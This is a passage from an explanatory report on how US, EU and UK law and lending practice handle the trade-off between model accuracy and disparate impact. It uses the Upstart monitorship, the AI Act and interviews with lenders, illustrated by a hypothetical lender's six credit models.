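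Most of the models it trained either fell outside even the wider interval or did not narrow the gap. Its 2022 report focused on two that did better.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error above the baseline | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

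The monitor concluded that it would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the baseline did, so its extra error presumably came from predicting early repayment. Model 4 missed more defaulters, though it wrongly flagged fewer people who would have paid.

The fall in profit is harder to interpret. Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so it would have gained directly from either model, while its partners would have borne the loss. Upstart replied that it depends on its partners' money and they are very sensitive to accuracy. The estimates also assume that the baseline's predictions are correct, which makes any model that disagrees with them look worse. In a separate check, all three models predicted too many defaults, so the true loss may have been smaller. The monitor accepted that a court might still treat the figures as evidence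 against the alternatives.

By the time the monitor finished its analysis, Upstart had replaced the baseline model, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later versions. Upstart refused the rule for judging performance but adopted nearly everything else, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. In place of that rule, it proposed that the parties design a programme offering lower interest rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to take part, and the monitorship ended without agreement.

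### An interval or a direct comparison

Upstart trains the baseline and alternative models on the same data, tests them on the same held-out parts, and checks whether the average of at least 15 paired differences could be due to chance. The monitor checked only whether the alternative's average fell within the baseline's interval.

The invented lender's M0 is 84.0% accurate on 10,000 test applicants, with a standard error of 0.37 percentage points. Its 95% interval runs from 83.3% to 84.7%, so M2, at 83.6%, qualifies. The monitor's narrower rule raises the lower limit to 83.63%, so M1 qualifies but M2 falls just short.

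To compare the models directly, the lender again counts the applicants on whom they disagree. Suppose this time that M0 and M2 disagree on 200 applicants and M0 is right about 120 of them. M0 then makes 40 more correct decisions than M2. If the models were equally good, the standard error of that difference would be the square root of 200, or about 14. The difference is 2.8 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, so M2 fails. If M0 and M1 disagree on 100 applicants and M0 is right about 55, the difference is 10 decisions, or one standard error, and M1 passes.

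Upstart's test is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate than another, because it compares the two directly. A sample with many hard cases lowers both models' scores. The interval includes uncertainty from this shared effect, which is irrelevant to which model is better, while a direct comparison removes most of it.

The monitor's main argument was that Upstart had deployed its baseline knowing that the error might fall anywhere within the interval, so it could hardly call an alternative in that range unacceptable. But a lender can accept that risk without accepting a lower average accuracy. With M0, it expects an accuracy of 84.0%, though it knows the figure might be 83.3%. If it switches to M2, it expects 83.6%, and the 95% interval moves down to between 82.9% and 84.3%.

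The monitor also compared its rule to "banding", a practice some courts have allowed, in which employers treat test scores within a certain range as equal. The analogy is weak here because banding makes sense when measurement error leaves it unclear which of two candidates did better, whereas the direct comparison shows that M0 is better than M2.

The monitor's stronger argument is that a real difference can be too small to matter. It tested this with a simplified baseline and an alternative trained on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from the first quarter of 2019, and it beat the baseline on two of the five parts of the later data. If small differences in testing disappear within months, a firm has little reason to insist on them. However, the monitor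 chose which inputs to remove from the alternative using data up to 2021, including those later loans. The experiment also covered only one later quarter, so its results are suggestive at best.

The monitor also worried that firms' testing could become "window-dressing" if they all used Upstart's standard. Developers tune a baseline to score well on a particular measure, so alternatives usually score worse on it, and a firm that accepts only equal scores would "rarely if ever" adopt one. Upstart replied that its approach can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. Research on model multiplicity gives Upstart some support. For example, the retrained model with M0's accuracy and a 14-point gap would pass a direct comparison.

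Upstart's practice suggests a middle course. It typically replaces its model only if the new one lowers the error by at least 1 point, because updates are costly. Upstart would therefore find it hard to argue that a loss of half a point was important. But that reasoning does not apply to Model 2, whose error was 4.8 points higher.

### How the amount of data changes the answer

A standard error, and any interval based on it, shrinks as a firm collects more data. With ten times as many test applicants and the same accuracy, M0's 95% interval would narrow to between 83.8% and 84.2%. M1's accuracy would stay inside the interval and M2's would fall outside it, although neither model had changed. The table assumes that the models disagree on the same proportion of applicants as before.

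| Test | M1, 10,000 applicants | M2, 10,000 applicants | M1, 100,000 applicants | M2, 100,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within M0's 95% interval | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Within M0's 68% interval | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Direct comparison | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A lender with 1,000 test applicants would have a 95% interval from 81.7% to 86.3%, which includes M4's accuracy. Under the rule, a small lender would therefore be expected to accept 210 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants, and a very large one almost none. Nothing in the legal wordings supports treating lenders differently by size.

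The same thing happened on a small scale at Upstart. The monitor's interval was 10 points with five test results. The monitor calculated that the 15 or more results Upstart normally used would bring the interval closer to 5 points, but thought 5 was probably too narrow because the extra results reused the same borrowers. Model 2 was still within 5 points, but only by 0.2. A firm that wanted to refuse alternatives could therefore run more tests to narrow the interval.

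The direct comparison has the same fault, and its tolerance falls to zero sooner because enough data will reveal even a trivial difference. With very little data, almost any model passes.

Both tests measure how precisely a firm knows its models' accuracy, not how much accuracy it can acceptably lose. A better procedure would be to set the largest acceptable loss first and then use the direct comparison to check whether an alternative stays within it. M2's loss is 0.40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.68, so a lender whose largest acceptable loss was 0.7 points would have to accept M2. More data would then narrow the interval around 0.40 instead of eventually disqualifying every alternative.

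The firm would still have to defend the limit. Black and colleagues argue that firms should have to justify both their measure of performance and the margin within which they treat two models as equal. The invented lender could do this in monetary terms. At its assumed costs of $5,000 per default and $1,000 per lost good loan, replacing M0 with M2 costs $360,000 per 10,000 applicants, which a court could compare with the lender's profits.

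### A duty to search

Under the usual reading of federal law, a firm can wait for a claimant to find an alternative. Black and colleagues argue that it should have to look for one before using a model in employment, housing or credit. They infer from model multiplicity that when a model has a disparate impact, there is almost always another that performs equally well with less disparate impact. Developers who tune only for performance are unlikely to find it. An employer has to show that a practice with a disparate impact is consistent with business necessity, and Black and colleagues think a model can hardly be necessary if a reasonable search would have found a less disparate one that worked as well. They would therefore require the firm to prove, as part of its defence, that it had made such a search. A claimant could still win by finding an alternative the firm had missed.

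They also think the firm is the right party to do the work. It has the data, the model and the staff, and it compares candidate models during development anyway. A claimant may not even know that a model has a disparate impact. The Upstart search took nearly two years despite the company's cooperation, and it ended after the company had moved to another model. (Two of the article's authors advised the NAACP Legal Defense Fund during the monitorship, though they drew only on its public reports.)

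The duty would require a firm to make reasonable efforts to reduce disparity, but not to find the least disparate model possible. What is reasonable would depend on the cost of each step, current good practice, the firm's resources and the size of the disparity. Some steps are inexpensive. In an example from Black and colleagues, the US tax authority needed no new data to reduce the disparate impact of its audit selection; it predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether a return was fraudulent.

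No court had ruled on such a duty when Black and colleagues wrote, but existing law gives it some support. The Uniform Guidelines call for employers to investigate alternatives when they validate a test. In December 1994 the Federal Reserve Board proposed requiring lenders to show that no less discriminatory alternative was available, but it dropped the proposal six months later after commenters objected. In 2013 HUD put the burden of proving that an alternative exists on claimants, so that neither side would have to prove a negative. Black and colleagues respond that a firm can prove it made a reasonable search without proving that no alternative exists.

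Scherer and co-authors had drawn the opposite conclusion from model multiplicity in 2019. Since nobody can be sure of finding the least disparate model, they thought it unfair to hold an employer liable for past use of a model when it knew of no better one. They wanted liability only for employers that had "actually considered and rejected" an alternative. But an employer would then be safest if it never looked for alternatives. The EEOC created a similar incentive in 2023, when it warned that employers might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm they had considered during development.

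Another objection is that equally accurate models may not be equally valuable to the firm. A lender that loses more on a default than on a refusal may care about total credit risk, and two equally accurate models can differ greatly on that. Black and colleagues accept this but reply that many models will also be equal on a stricter measure, though fewer than are equal on accuracy. They do not want courts to accept net revenue as the measure without question, because a firm could then use it to reject any alternative. That danger is real, but ignoring revenue is also dangerous, because M1 makes only 10 more wrong decisions than M0 yet loses the lender $150,000 on the assumed costs.

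The evidence that firms can find an alternative is also weaker than the claim that one almost always exists. In Laufer and colleagues' experiments, repeated retraining gave no reliable benefit on a small data set. There is still a case for a duty to search, since a firm that searches reasonably and finds nothing has complied. But the result means that the duty would achieve less for small lenders than for large ones.

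Civil rights advocates could object that a duty to search does not guarantee improvement. Black and colleagues concede this and add that a search should not excuse a model that nobody should use. They give the example of tenant screening, which relies on criminal, eviction and credit records that reflect past discrimination. They also argue that searching is not itself disparate treatment, because the law has long encouraged firms to examine their own practices for bias. That argument is harder to make to federal agencies now than it was in 2024.

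### What remains after the change to Regulation B

The CFPB's 2026 rule affects the same kind of lending that the monitor studied. Upstart's consumer loans fell mainly under ECOA, and the monitor designed its standard around the phrase "reasonably be achieved as well". No federal regulation now requires lenders to look for alternatives to the models they use for personal loans or credit cards, though the pending lawsuits could change that.

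The argument for a duty to search is strongest in hiring, because Title VII itself contains both the business necessity requirement and the claimant's right to propose an alternative. DOJ's reading would weaken that argument, since an employer could show a rational connection to a valid purpose without searching. For mortgages, the requirement that a lender show a practice is "necessary" comes from HUD's regulation, so removing the regulation would weaken the argument there too.

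New Jersey's rule already goes further than Black and colleagues proposed, because a mortgage lender there bears the whole burden of proof on alternatives. Unless the mortgage bankers' lawsuit succeeds, the lender would have to explain why it could not accept M2's loss of 0.4 points.

Black and colleagues agree with DOJ that refusing an equally effective, less disparate alternative can be evidence of intentional discrimination. In principle, the same inference could apply to credit, where disparate treatment is still illegal. A lender that knew about the retrained model with the 14-point gap and kept M0 would be taking a legal risk in any of these areas. A lender that refused M2 could at least cite the 40 additional wrong decisions.

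## What European law asks in place of a numerical threshold

Under US federal law, a lender that keeps M0 can usually wait for a claimant to prove that another model would meet the lender's needs. Under EU equality law, by contrast, the lender must prove that it needs M0 once a claimant has shown that the model disadvantages a protected group. But neither the EU's legislature nor its Court of Justice has set a ratio at which that duty begins, or an amount of accuracy that makes a model necessary.

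### Disadvantage, then justification

The EU's four main equality directives, which member states write into their own law, forbid two kinds of discrimination. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains both. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected characteristic. It cannot be justified, apart from a few statutory exceptions, and unlike disparate treatment in the US it does not require intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

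The protection is widest in employment. For goods and services, including loans, the directives cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. If the hypothetical lender's group B were applicants over 60, a claimant would have to rely on national law, which is stricter than the directives in many member states.

The Court of Justice introduced the concept in *Bilka* (1986), a case about a German department store that kept part-time workers, most of them women, out of its pension scheme. The Court held that the store could defend the rule by showing that it met a real need of the business and was appropriate and necessary for that purpose. Showing only that the rule benefits the business is not enough, because a firm can benefit from a rule without needing it.

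### How judges read the statistics

*Seymour-Smith* (1999) comes closest to a numerical test. British workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met in 1985. The Court of Justice asked whether a "considerably smaller" percentage of women could meet it, and thought the figures did not appear to show this. But it added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap had persisted and needed justifying, and then accepted the government's justification.

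The ratio in that case was 0.89, which would easily pass the US four-fifths rule. It falls between the invented lender's M3 (0.85) and M4 (0.90). The relative gap is larger when failure rates are compared. 31.1% of women failed the condition against 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to be excluded.

In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed meters at least six metres up in a mainly Roma district and at an accessible height elsewhere. It held that a particular disadvantage need not be serious or obvious. But it also described indirect discrimination as a measure that disadvantages far more people in the protected group than outside it, so either side in a dispute over M4 could cite the judgment.

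Claimants may not need statistics. *Kalliri* (2017) concerned a Greek rule that police recruits had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule excluded far more women than men, which was obvious without a significance test. Where claimants do rely on statistics, national courts decide whether the figures cover enough people and reflect more than chance or a short-term fluctuation.

The Court of Justice interprets the directives and national courts apply its interpretation to the facts, which is one reason no fixed ratio has emerged. National judges also have to decide whom to compare. In a lending case, they could compare everyone who applied, everyone who applied for the same product, or only applicants who would have repaid, and the gap between groups may differ with each choice.

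Some disparities are so large that the lack of a numerical threshold doesn't matter. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes two decisions from 2025 about job advertisements on Facebook. In France, the platform's algorithm showed an advertisement for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and one for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although neither advertiser had asked for a particular sex. The French equalities regulator found this discriminatory, as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had done earlier that year. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling. It had argued that its algorithm looks for the people most likely to be interested, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine.

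### Whether the lender needs M0

A court would very probably treat M0's 18-point gap as a particular disadvantage, and avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim. M0 is also an appropriate means because it predicts repayment better than the other five models, so the dispute would be about whether using it is necessary.

Under *CHEZ*, a court first asks whether a less harmful measure would achieve the aim as effectively. If none would, the court must still ask whether the harm is out of proportion to the aim.

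M0 would fail the first stage because the retrained model matched its accuracy with a 14-point gap. M2 alone might not be enough to make M0 fail, because it makes 40 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants. That depends largely on how the lender describes its aim. If the aim is the highest possible accuracy, only the most accurate model can ever be necessary, and the test protects whatever the lender has built. If the aim is to keep losses at a level the business can bear, M2 may achieve it just as well. *Bilka*'s reference to a real need favours the second description. In *Kalliri*, the Court also considered the purpose behind a height requirement. It doubted that police work depends on height, and suggested that physical tests would select capable officers with less harm to women.

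At the second stage, the court weighs the 0.4 points of accuracy against the harm to group B. λ represents the same trade-off, but here the judge sets the weight afterwards. Replacing M0 with M2 would add 40 repaid loans and 80 defaults, and would cost the lender $360,000 on the earlier assumptions. A claimant would emphasise the 40 good borrowers whom M0 turns away. The lender would reply that the 18-point gap exaggerates the harm, because two thirds of the extra loans would default.

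The lender cannot rely on cost alone. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), a case about job-sharing in the Irish civil service, the Court held that an employer may not justify discrimination solely on the ground that ending it would be expensive. Losses on defaults differ from that expense because the purpose of a credit model is to avoid them, but the lender would still have to explain why it needs to avoid these particular losses.

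A court could reasonably decide either way on M2. It would find it harder to require M3, because moving from M2 to M3 adds 60 defaults and no good loans. So the European test probably narrows the lender's choice to M2 or a model as accurate as M0 but less disparate. It does so without setting a ratio, but the lender cannot be sure of this in advance.

A claimant may have trouble getting that far. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, although the employer's refusal to disclose anything could count against it in court. A rejected borrower who suspects that M0 discriminates would have even less evidence.

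### Why fairness may resist automation

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) reviews European and national case law and finds very few fixed thresholds. Judges choose the disadvantaged group, the comparison group and the evidence to suit the facts and local circumstances, so a developer cannot reproduce their approach by entering a number. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and argue that its flexibility is intentional.

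They add that algorithms deprive the law of two things it has relied on, people's ability to notice unequal treatment and judges' ability to examine a complicated system part by part. People used to notice when an employer passed them over for a colleague, but they don't notice an advertisement or a lower price that never appears on their screen. In a Hungarian dispute over public housing, judges could examine each housing policy separately and ask whether it was fair. They can't do this with a model that combines hundreds of inputs into one score, because it has no separate policies to examine.

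Their proposal is a common statistical baseline called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the approvals, both overall and among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect. Under M0, group B accounts for 26.6% of refusals and 14.9% of approvals. Suppose the lender then separates small loans from large ones:

| | Group A applicants | Approved | Group B applicants | Approved |
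|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 6,000 | 4,200 (70%) | 600 | 420 (70%) |
| Large loans | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 1,400 | 420 (30%) |
| All loans | 8,000 | 4,800 (60%) | 2,000 | 840 (42%) |

Within each loan size, the two groups have the same approval rate, so group B's share of refusals equals its share of approvals and the conditional disparity is zero. The 18-point gap exists entirely because group B applies for larger loans.

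This clears the lender only if loan size is a fair basis for comparison. It may be, if larger loans are riskier. But if group B asks for larger loans because it has less family wealth to draw on, a judge might see the difference in loan size as part of the disadvantage. In a segregated city, a lender could make a gap disappear in the same way by conditioning on postcode. Wachter and colleagues leave such decisions to judges. They want the measure to give courts, regulators, firms and claimants the same starting figures, and attach no threshold to it.

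Weerts and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the perspective of computer science. A developer who asks what value a fairness metric must have to comply with the law will usually be told that it depends. Weerts and colleagues argue that law and computer science both leave their moral assumptions unstated, and warn that lawyers tend to overestimate what technical corrections can do.

A developer has to choose a value for ε before any judge sees the case. Contextual judgement suits a court, which reviews one rule after the fact with both parties present. It is much less help to a developer, who may be told five years later that the chosen value was too loose. This is a fair complaint about the law's usefulness, but it does not show that any particular number would be right.

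### The limits on positive action

European law also limits how a lender may close the gap. Group-specific cut-offs would normally be direct discrimination, because protected characteristics may not enter the decision. The Court has been strict about this even where the characteristic helps prediction. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it struck down the exception that had let insurers use actuarial data to charge men and women different premiums.

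The main way around the ban is positive action, the European term for measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages. The leading cases concern public employers that favoured women:

| Case | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Women had automatic priority over equally qualified men where women were under-represented | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same priority, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance | Lawful, if the employer assessed every candidate individually |
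| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | A sufficiently qualified woman had priority over a better qualified man, unless the difference was very large | Unlawful |

Sakata and Fukuchi's thresholds, which are lower for group B, look closer to *Kalanke* than to *Marschall* because the preference is automatic and nobody considers the individual. At the margin they also resemble *Abrahamsson*, because a group B applicant with a 41% chance of repaying gets a loan and a group A applicant with a 52% chance does not. The directives allow member states to adopt positive action, so a private lender would need permission under national law.

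A penalty or tolerance used only in training is easier to defend, because the finished model does not use applicants' group membership. The lender can also argue that it is removing an indirectly discriminatory practice, as the law requires, and not favouring anyone, just as a police force that drops a height rule is not giving women a preference. This argument is strong for M2 and weaker for M5, which sorts applicants so much less accurately that the lender would struggle to call the change a correction.

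Weerts and colleagues note that using a proxy "inseparably linked" to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex, can count as direct discrimination. A penalised model that learned to reward such a proxy could therefore discriminate directly even if applicants' sex was never an input. *CHEZ* also suggests that a measure adopted for reasons related to ethnic origin can be direct discrimination if it treats people less favourably, so a refused applicant from group A might cite the lender's reasons for choosing λ. Whether either argument would succeed against a training method is unsettled.

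### What the AI Act requires

The equality directives apply to any decision, whether or not it involves a computer. The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops the system. A lender that builds its own model is both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for the user.

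The duties for these systems were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, and according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026, they now apply from 2 December 2027. The deferral covers credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms. The duties themselves, in the marked-up text of Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave the important quantities to the provider:

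| Article | What the provider must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level | The metrics, the thresholds and the meaning of "acceptable" |
| 10 | Examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them | How much bias is too much |
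| 13 | Report performance for specific groups "when appropriate" | When that is |
| 15 | Achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and declare it | The level |

Article 10 does not provide a value for ε. It requires providers to look for bias that could cause discrimination forbidden by EU law, but that law sets no numerical limit either. Article 9(4) comes closest in the Act to addressing the trade-off. It requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to strike an "appropriate balance" in meeting them, a phrase the lender could cite in support of M1, M2 or M3.

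In *Fair-Enough AI*, the law professors Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky criticise regulators in general for demanding fairness without saying which kind should prevail when different kinds conflict. An example from Napolitano shows how badly they can conflict. A hiring tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified people in one and 20 in the other. If it finds 80% of the qualified people in both groups and recommends nobody else, it recommends 40 from the first and 16 from the second. The tool satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, but its adverse impact ratio is 0.40. The Act requires the tool's provider to deal with bias but does not specify whether a tool with these results is biased.

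Wachter and colleagues' defence of flexibility could answer Bambauer and Zarsky's objection. Another possible answer is that a single European threshold would work poorly for hiring, credit and school admissions alike, as the four-fifths rule does when lenders use it. But the objection is about which measures should take priority, and a legislature could rank them for one sector without setting a numerical threshold.

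### Using sensitive data to correct bias

To measure a gap, a lender has to know who belongs to which group. EU data protection law heavily restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines how the Act tries to deal with this clash between data protection and non-discrimination law. Sex is not a special category, so the lender can check for a gap between men and women under the ordinary data protection rules.

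The original exception, Article 10(5), let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and widened it. Providers of other systems can now use it too, as can deployers, so a bank that buys its credit model from a vendor may test the model itself with such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) explains in its recitals that deployers can also cause bias, and so can tools outside the high-risk list, such as those that score applications for public permits. The duties have been postponed, but the exception already applies so that firms can prepare.

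The firm may process the data only when strictly necessary, and must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit access, may not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. For the wider group of firms, Article 4a permits testing but does not require it.

These conditions affect the choice of method. Comparing M0 to M5 once, or training with a penalty, requires group data only for past applicants and only temporarily. Group-specific thresholds require every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the model is in use, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete that data. Deletion also makes it harder to remeasure the gap when the applicants change. The exception shows that the legislature expects firms to use group data for correction, but it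 covers only data protection, so a correction that Article 4a permits could still be direct discrimination.

### A European standard for managing bias

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by late October 2026 they had completed only one standard, on quality management.

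The European standard on bias, prEN 18283, is a draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, describes its subject as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Under that wording, what counts as bias depends partly on the firms' own specifications.

As Napolitano describes it, the draft prescribes a process but no numerical threshold. A provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, choose and justify a metric for each risk, and fix its tolerances before testing. The provider records all this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot do best on every metric at once. A companion draft on risk management similarly requires objective criteria for acceptable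 risk but, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Two parts of the process could still change the lender's choice. Setting the tolerance before testing the six models prevents the lender from choosing a limit to fit the model it prefers. The draft also calls for tests to show that a system is acceptable, rather than presuming it is until someone proves otherwise. A lender with a minimum ratio of 0.80 would therefore probably need M3 instead of M2, to leave a margin for sampling error.

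But nothing in this account stops the lender from choosing a tolerance of 18 points, writing a justification and keeping M0. The most likely check is that an official reads the justification and finds it weak. Napolitano points out that applicants have no right to see the bias profile and that most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Testing the data and the system's output is mandatory, but testing real-world outcomes is only recommended. The standards-development process is not very open either, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make it more transparent.

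The presumption is also limited to the AI Act. It doesn't cover the equality directives, so a lender with a complete bias profile could still lose an indirect discrimination case over M0. The profile might even help the claimant if a court ordered the lender to disclose it, because it would show which alternatives the lender had considered.

### Where the United Kingdom differs

Britain's Equality Act 2010 uses nearly the same test as the directives. The firm has to show that its practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and the Act sets no fixed ratio. For services such as credit, the Act covers more characteristics than the EU directives, including disability, religion and sexual orientation. It also covers age, but financial firms may take age into account if they assess risk using relevant information they can reasonably rely on.

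The UK Supreme Court's ruling in *Essop* (2017) is especially useful to people who challenge opaque models. Ethnic minority candidates for promotion in the Home Office passed a compulsory test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could explain why. The Court held that claimants must show that the test produced the disparity, but need not explain why it did. Similarly, a borrower would not have to work out which of M0's inputs disadvantaged group B. Lady Hale added that a sensible employer would monitor its practices for such effects and see whether it could modify them and still achieve its aims. This is close to the search for alternatives that Black and colleagues want US law to require.

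Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before they act. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police breached this duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased.

British law also allows somewhat more positive action. The Act lets any public or private organisation take proportionate steps to help a group overcome a disadvantage connected to a protected characteristic. In recruitment and promotion, an employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged group only if the candidates are equally qualified and the employer has no general policy of preferring members of that group. A lender could rely on the broader provision for outreach or advice, but separate approval thresholds would be much harder to justify as proportionate.

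A lender that operates only in Britain is subject to data protection law but not to the EU's AI Act. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, treats fairness under that law as separate from compliance with the Equality Act. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* warns that complying with either law "will not guarantee compliance with the other". A British lender that had justified M2 to an equality lawyer would still need to assess whether its use of applicants' data was fair.

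## How institutions set the value and who decides

Neither US nor European law specifies how much accuracy a lender must give up for fairness, so someone inside the firm has to choose a figure. Outsiders knew little about how firms do this until June 2026, when *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen et al.) reported on interviews with 35 people who build, test or regulate lending models.

The researchers approached more than 100 people through their own contacts and referrals. Those who agreed to take part were engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations. Each interview lasted up to an hour, with different questions for each role, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes. This method can show which practices exist, but not how common they are. Nobody from a small lender or a state regulator took part, and some participants may have described their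 firms too favourably. Black and Koepke, two of the lead researchers, had written the 2024 article that called for a duty to search for alternatives, so they were not neutral on the subject. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B.

### How a firm arrives at a limit

Every participant who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team. Firms commonly rate the risk of each new model by how directly it affects customers and run a full disparate impact test on the riskiest models.

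A lenient test can end the process before anyone discusses accuracy. One lawyer's institution compared a model's predicted default rates with each group's past default rates, and treated the model as low risk if it did not widen the difference between groups. M0 might well pass that test despite its 18-point gap. Another lawyer's firm often skipped the test for models built on ordinary credit data because it was confident it could justify them as common practice.

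If the test finds a disparity that the firm considers large enough, staff look for a less discriminatory model, and the firm has to decide how much performance to give up for one. Black and colleagues found that firms nearly always make this decision ad hoc. One participant, who had worked as both an engineer and a regulator, was not sure they had seen two institutions handle the allowable loss the same way.

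Participants mostly blamed the lack of a figure from regulators. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), which drew on discussions with more than 130 people from lenders, advocacy groups and other organisations, had already noted this. Firms also decide for themselves how large a disparity must be before they act on it, based on their customers, strategy, experience with similar models and past dealings with regulators.

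Firms also measure performance in different ways, so a limit used at one may not be meaningful at another. Some use accuracy, some forecast the dollars lost, and others use the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. Another common measure is the KS statistic. A larger share of repayers than of defaulters should score above any given cut-off, and KS is the largest difference between those two shares across all cut-offs.

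### Who has the last word

Model-risk staff check that a model is accurate and stable, as bank regulators require, and they tend to resist any loss of performance. Fair lending staff will accept a small loss for a worthwhile reduction in disparity. An engineer said the two sides had to "hash it out", and a third-party participant called the trade-off "the source of half of my misery in life".

The business side makes the final decision, with advice from fair lending staff. An executive can conclude that a fairer model is not worth its cost and keep the original, but the business then takes on the legal risk of doing so. One lawyer did not think banks are expected to make decisions that lose money.

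Many firms also separate the people who build models from the people who test them for bias, because they fear that using data on race during development would be disparate treatment. At some firms the builders can't even see the test results. An engineer described builders who "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong with it. Nobody at such a firm can draw a trade-off curve, because that requires both adjusting λ and seeing how the gap between groups changes.

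At one institution, model builders could use an automatic tool to estimate a model's bias without seeing anyone's race, but the firm limited how many times they could run it so that they could not infer the underlying data.

The separation helps explain why most participants named "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove one input at a time and retrain, as their main way to reduce disparity. In FinRegLab's own tests, removing or changing a few inputs lowered performance with little or no gain in fairness, while automated searches produced a range of models with larger fairness gains and smaller performance losses. A firm can therefore set a generous limit and still find no model worth adopting within it. If the invented lender's drop-one search found only a model with 83.2% accuracy and a 17-point gap, the lender could truthfully report that it had searched and found nothing worth adopting,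 although M2 is better on both measures.

Participants said fair lending staff got their influence more from regular examinations by regulators than from the threat of lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The CFPB has since almost stopped examining lenders for disparate impact. Firms probably tolerate no more loss now than at the time of the interviews, and may tolerate less.

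### What the limits select

The strictest firms allow no loss of predictive performance. A former regulator described several as "0 change", and another participant had met modellers who would reject a KS of 0.49 because the baseline's was 0.50. Under this rule, the lender keeps M0 unless it finds an alternative like the retrained model with the same accuracy as M0 and a 14-point gap.

Some firms require a new model to outperform the one they already use. According to Relman Colfax, Upstart generally updated its model only when the candidate performed better by a statistically significant margin. That rule, if applied to fairer alternatives, would exclude even the retrained model, which only equals M0. But the result depends on which model the firm is using. If the invented lender built M0 to replace an older model with 82.5% accuracy, M3 would also improve on the older one.

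A few firms search more thoroughly, training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1–2%. The tolerance could be in percentage points or a share of the baseline's performance, and at 1% the choice of model depends on which is meant. M3, which is exactly 83.0% accurate, is allowed if accuracy can fall by one percentage point, but if it can fall by only 1% of M0's accuracy, the minimum is 83.2% and the firm would choose M2.

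The loosest limit comes from model validation, in which a lender checks a new model on loans made after those used to develop it. Performance usually drops on the later loans, and a lender might accept a drop in KS of up to 5%. According to Relman Colfax, lenders may then apply the same limit to fairer alternatives. It gave 5% only as an example, so the figure is weak evidence of what most lenders allow. A limit based on the baseline's confidence interval has even less support in practice, because Relman Colfax itself proposed it for Upstart, and Upstart refused it.

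| Largest loss allowed | Model selected |
|---|---|
| None | M0, or a retrained model of equal accuracy |
| Baseline's 68% interval | M1 |
| Baseline's 95% interval | M2 |
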